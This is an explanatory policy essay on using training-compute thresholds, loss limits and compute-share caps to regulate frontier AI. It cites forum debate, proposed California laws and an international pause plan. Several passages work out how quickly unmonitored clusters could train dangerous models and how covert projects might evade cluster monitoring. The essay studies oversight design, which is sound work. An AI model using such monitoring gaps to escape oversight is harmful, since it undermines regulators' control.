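The result depends on algorithms continuing to need more compute. The model excludes the possibility that AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips, which is roughly what McCandlish thinks may happen. Anthropic's small training runs don't settle the question, because its total spending on compute, including research, still grew quickly. A government that relied on the seven-year delay would be badly unprepared if McCandlish is right.

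Faster algorithmic progress also threatens agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. One proposed agreement is Plan A, in which Lifland and other researchers call for an international effort to control when AI systems above a certain capability are developed. According to backslashN's summary, developers could safely publish algorithmic advances under Plan A because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that Anthropic's disclosure means smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon be dangerous, or already are.

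Another forum user, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long. A frontier model seems to need less compute than people thought, and better algorithms seem easier to find. Because Plan A would make developers publish those algorithms, a covert project could also skip most of the experiments.

Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He assumes Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If methods have become three times as efficient since then, a new model at the same level would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and one at the level of Fable 5.2 would take more.

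Those amounts require clusters of quite different sizes. At 40% utilisation over 8.6 months, a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 33,000 H100s and a run of 10²⁶ needs about 11,000. Suppose an agreement monitored every cluster of more than 10,000 H100s. A model that needs 33,000 chips today could be trained on an unmonitored cluster after 1.7 years if efficiency doubled annually, 1.1 years if it tripled and eight months if it grew sixfold. Inspectors could lower the limit, but they would then have many more sites to watch.

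### Compute as a first filter

Despite these problems, compute is hard to replace as a measure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. Belfield points out that people often discover what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Large clusters are also easy to detect, and developers with small runs avoid compliance costs. He concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training over many sites.

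This supports using compute to decide which models need a closer look, and other criteria to decide what their developers must do. The threshold can then be low, because including a harmless model leads only to a notification and some tests, while missing a dangerous one may be much worse.

Capability tests measure more directly what regulators care about. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot initiative, combined a capability requirement with company-size criteria. According to California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), a new commission would have set the capability threshold. It would have had to choose tests that stay informative as models improve, and results would have come only once there was a model to test.

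Pretraining loss can be measured before a product is finished, and it falls when methods improve as well as when runs grow. Under Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, each lab would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring how AI behaves.

A limit based on loss would still leave out reinforcement learning, and loss is hard to compare across companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, nevertheless finds loss useful, at first mainly for comparing models within one family. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Without such predictions, a regulator would have little basis for choosing the limit.

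Regulators would still need forecasts if they based thresholds on loss. If loss fell at its 2022 to 2025 pace, OpenAI would take four and a half years to reach a limit 0.1 below its latest published loss, but at the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, it would take under eight months.

Other proposals regulate the developer's total effort instead of individual models. Anthropic has published measurements of how it divides its compute and plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes requiring regular disclosures, checked by an independent auditor, and then limiting the share of compute that goes into making models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid self-improvement by AI) by a year.

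A simple calculation gives a similar answer. In their example disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute. Cutting that to 15% leaves less than a quarter as much, but the company's total compute keeps growing. If the total grows 2.5 to 4 times a year, 15% of it will equal the original amount after 1.0 to 1.6 years. A company could also shorten the delay by labelling capabilities research as something else, which is why the auditor matters.

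This approach would have covered Anthropic's research even when its final runs stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) think a state could pass a limit early in 2027 on the share of compute used for R&D.

### Rules that can tolerate a wrong forecast

Regulators can't avoid forecasting, but they can reduce the harm from a wrong forecast. They can start by treating the date when a training run will first cross a threshold as a range and planning for both ends of it. An agency that expects the first run of 10²⁸ FLOP between mid-2027 and early 2030 should have its evaluators ready by mid-2027, but should avoid committing to a large permanent staff until such runs appear.

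If efficiency improves by a factor of 2 to 6 a year, the right threshold for a fixed capability is uncertain by a factor of 3 after one year and 27 after three. Annual reviews would therefore prevent most of the error, provided that someone has the power to act on them. The EU can raise or lower its threshold. An early California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 described a power for the Attorney General to update the definition of a large developer, but later amendments removed it. Instead, the state's technology department must recommend changes each year from 2027, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

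Under SB 1047, if the responsible agency had not set new compute thresholds by January 2027, the original definition would have stayed in force. This default would have kept the law from lapsing, but it might have left an outdated compute threshold in place.

California may soon rely less on thresholds. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development and a power to order emergency shutdowns. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much testing to require of small companies. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) treats which companies to cover as one of the design choices that will shape California's approach for years.

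Using several triggers protects against an error in one of them only if meeting any one is enough. SB 1047 required a model to exceed both the compute and the cost threshold, so an error in either could have left the model uncovered. The California initiative listed company valuation, capital raised, R&D spending, revenue, training compute and number of staff. A $500 million limit on annual R&D spending would cover Anthropic however efficient its training became. A follower that spent as little as DeepSeek did on V3 could stay below both the R&D and compute limits, so a law meant to cover it would need a capability test that applies regardless of size.
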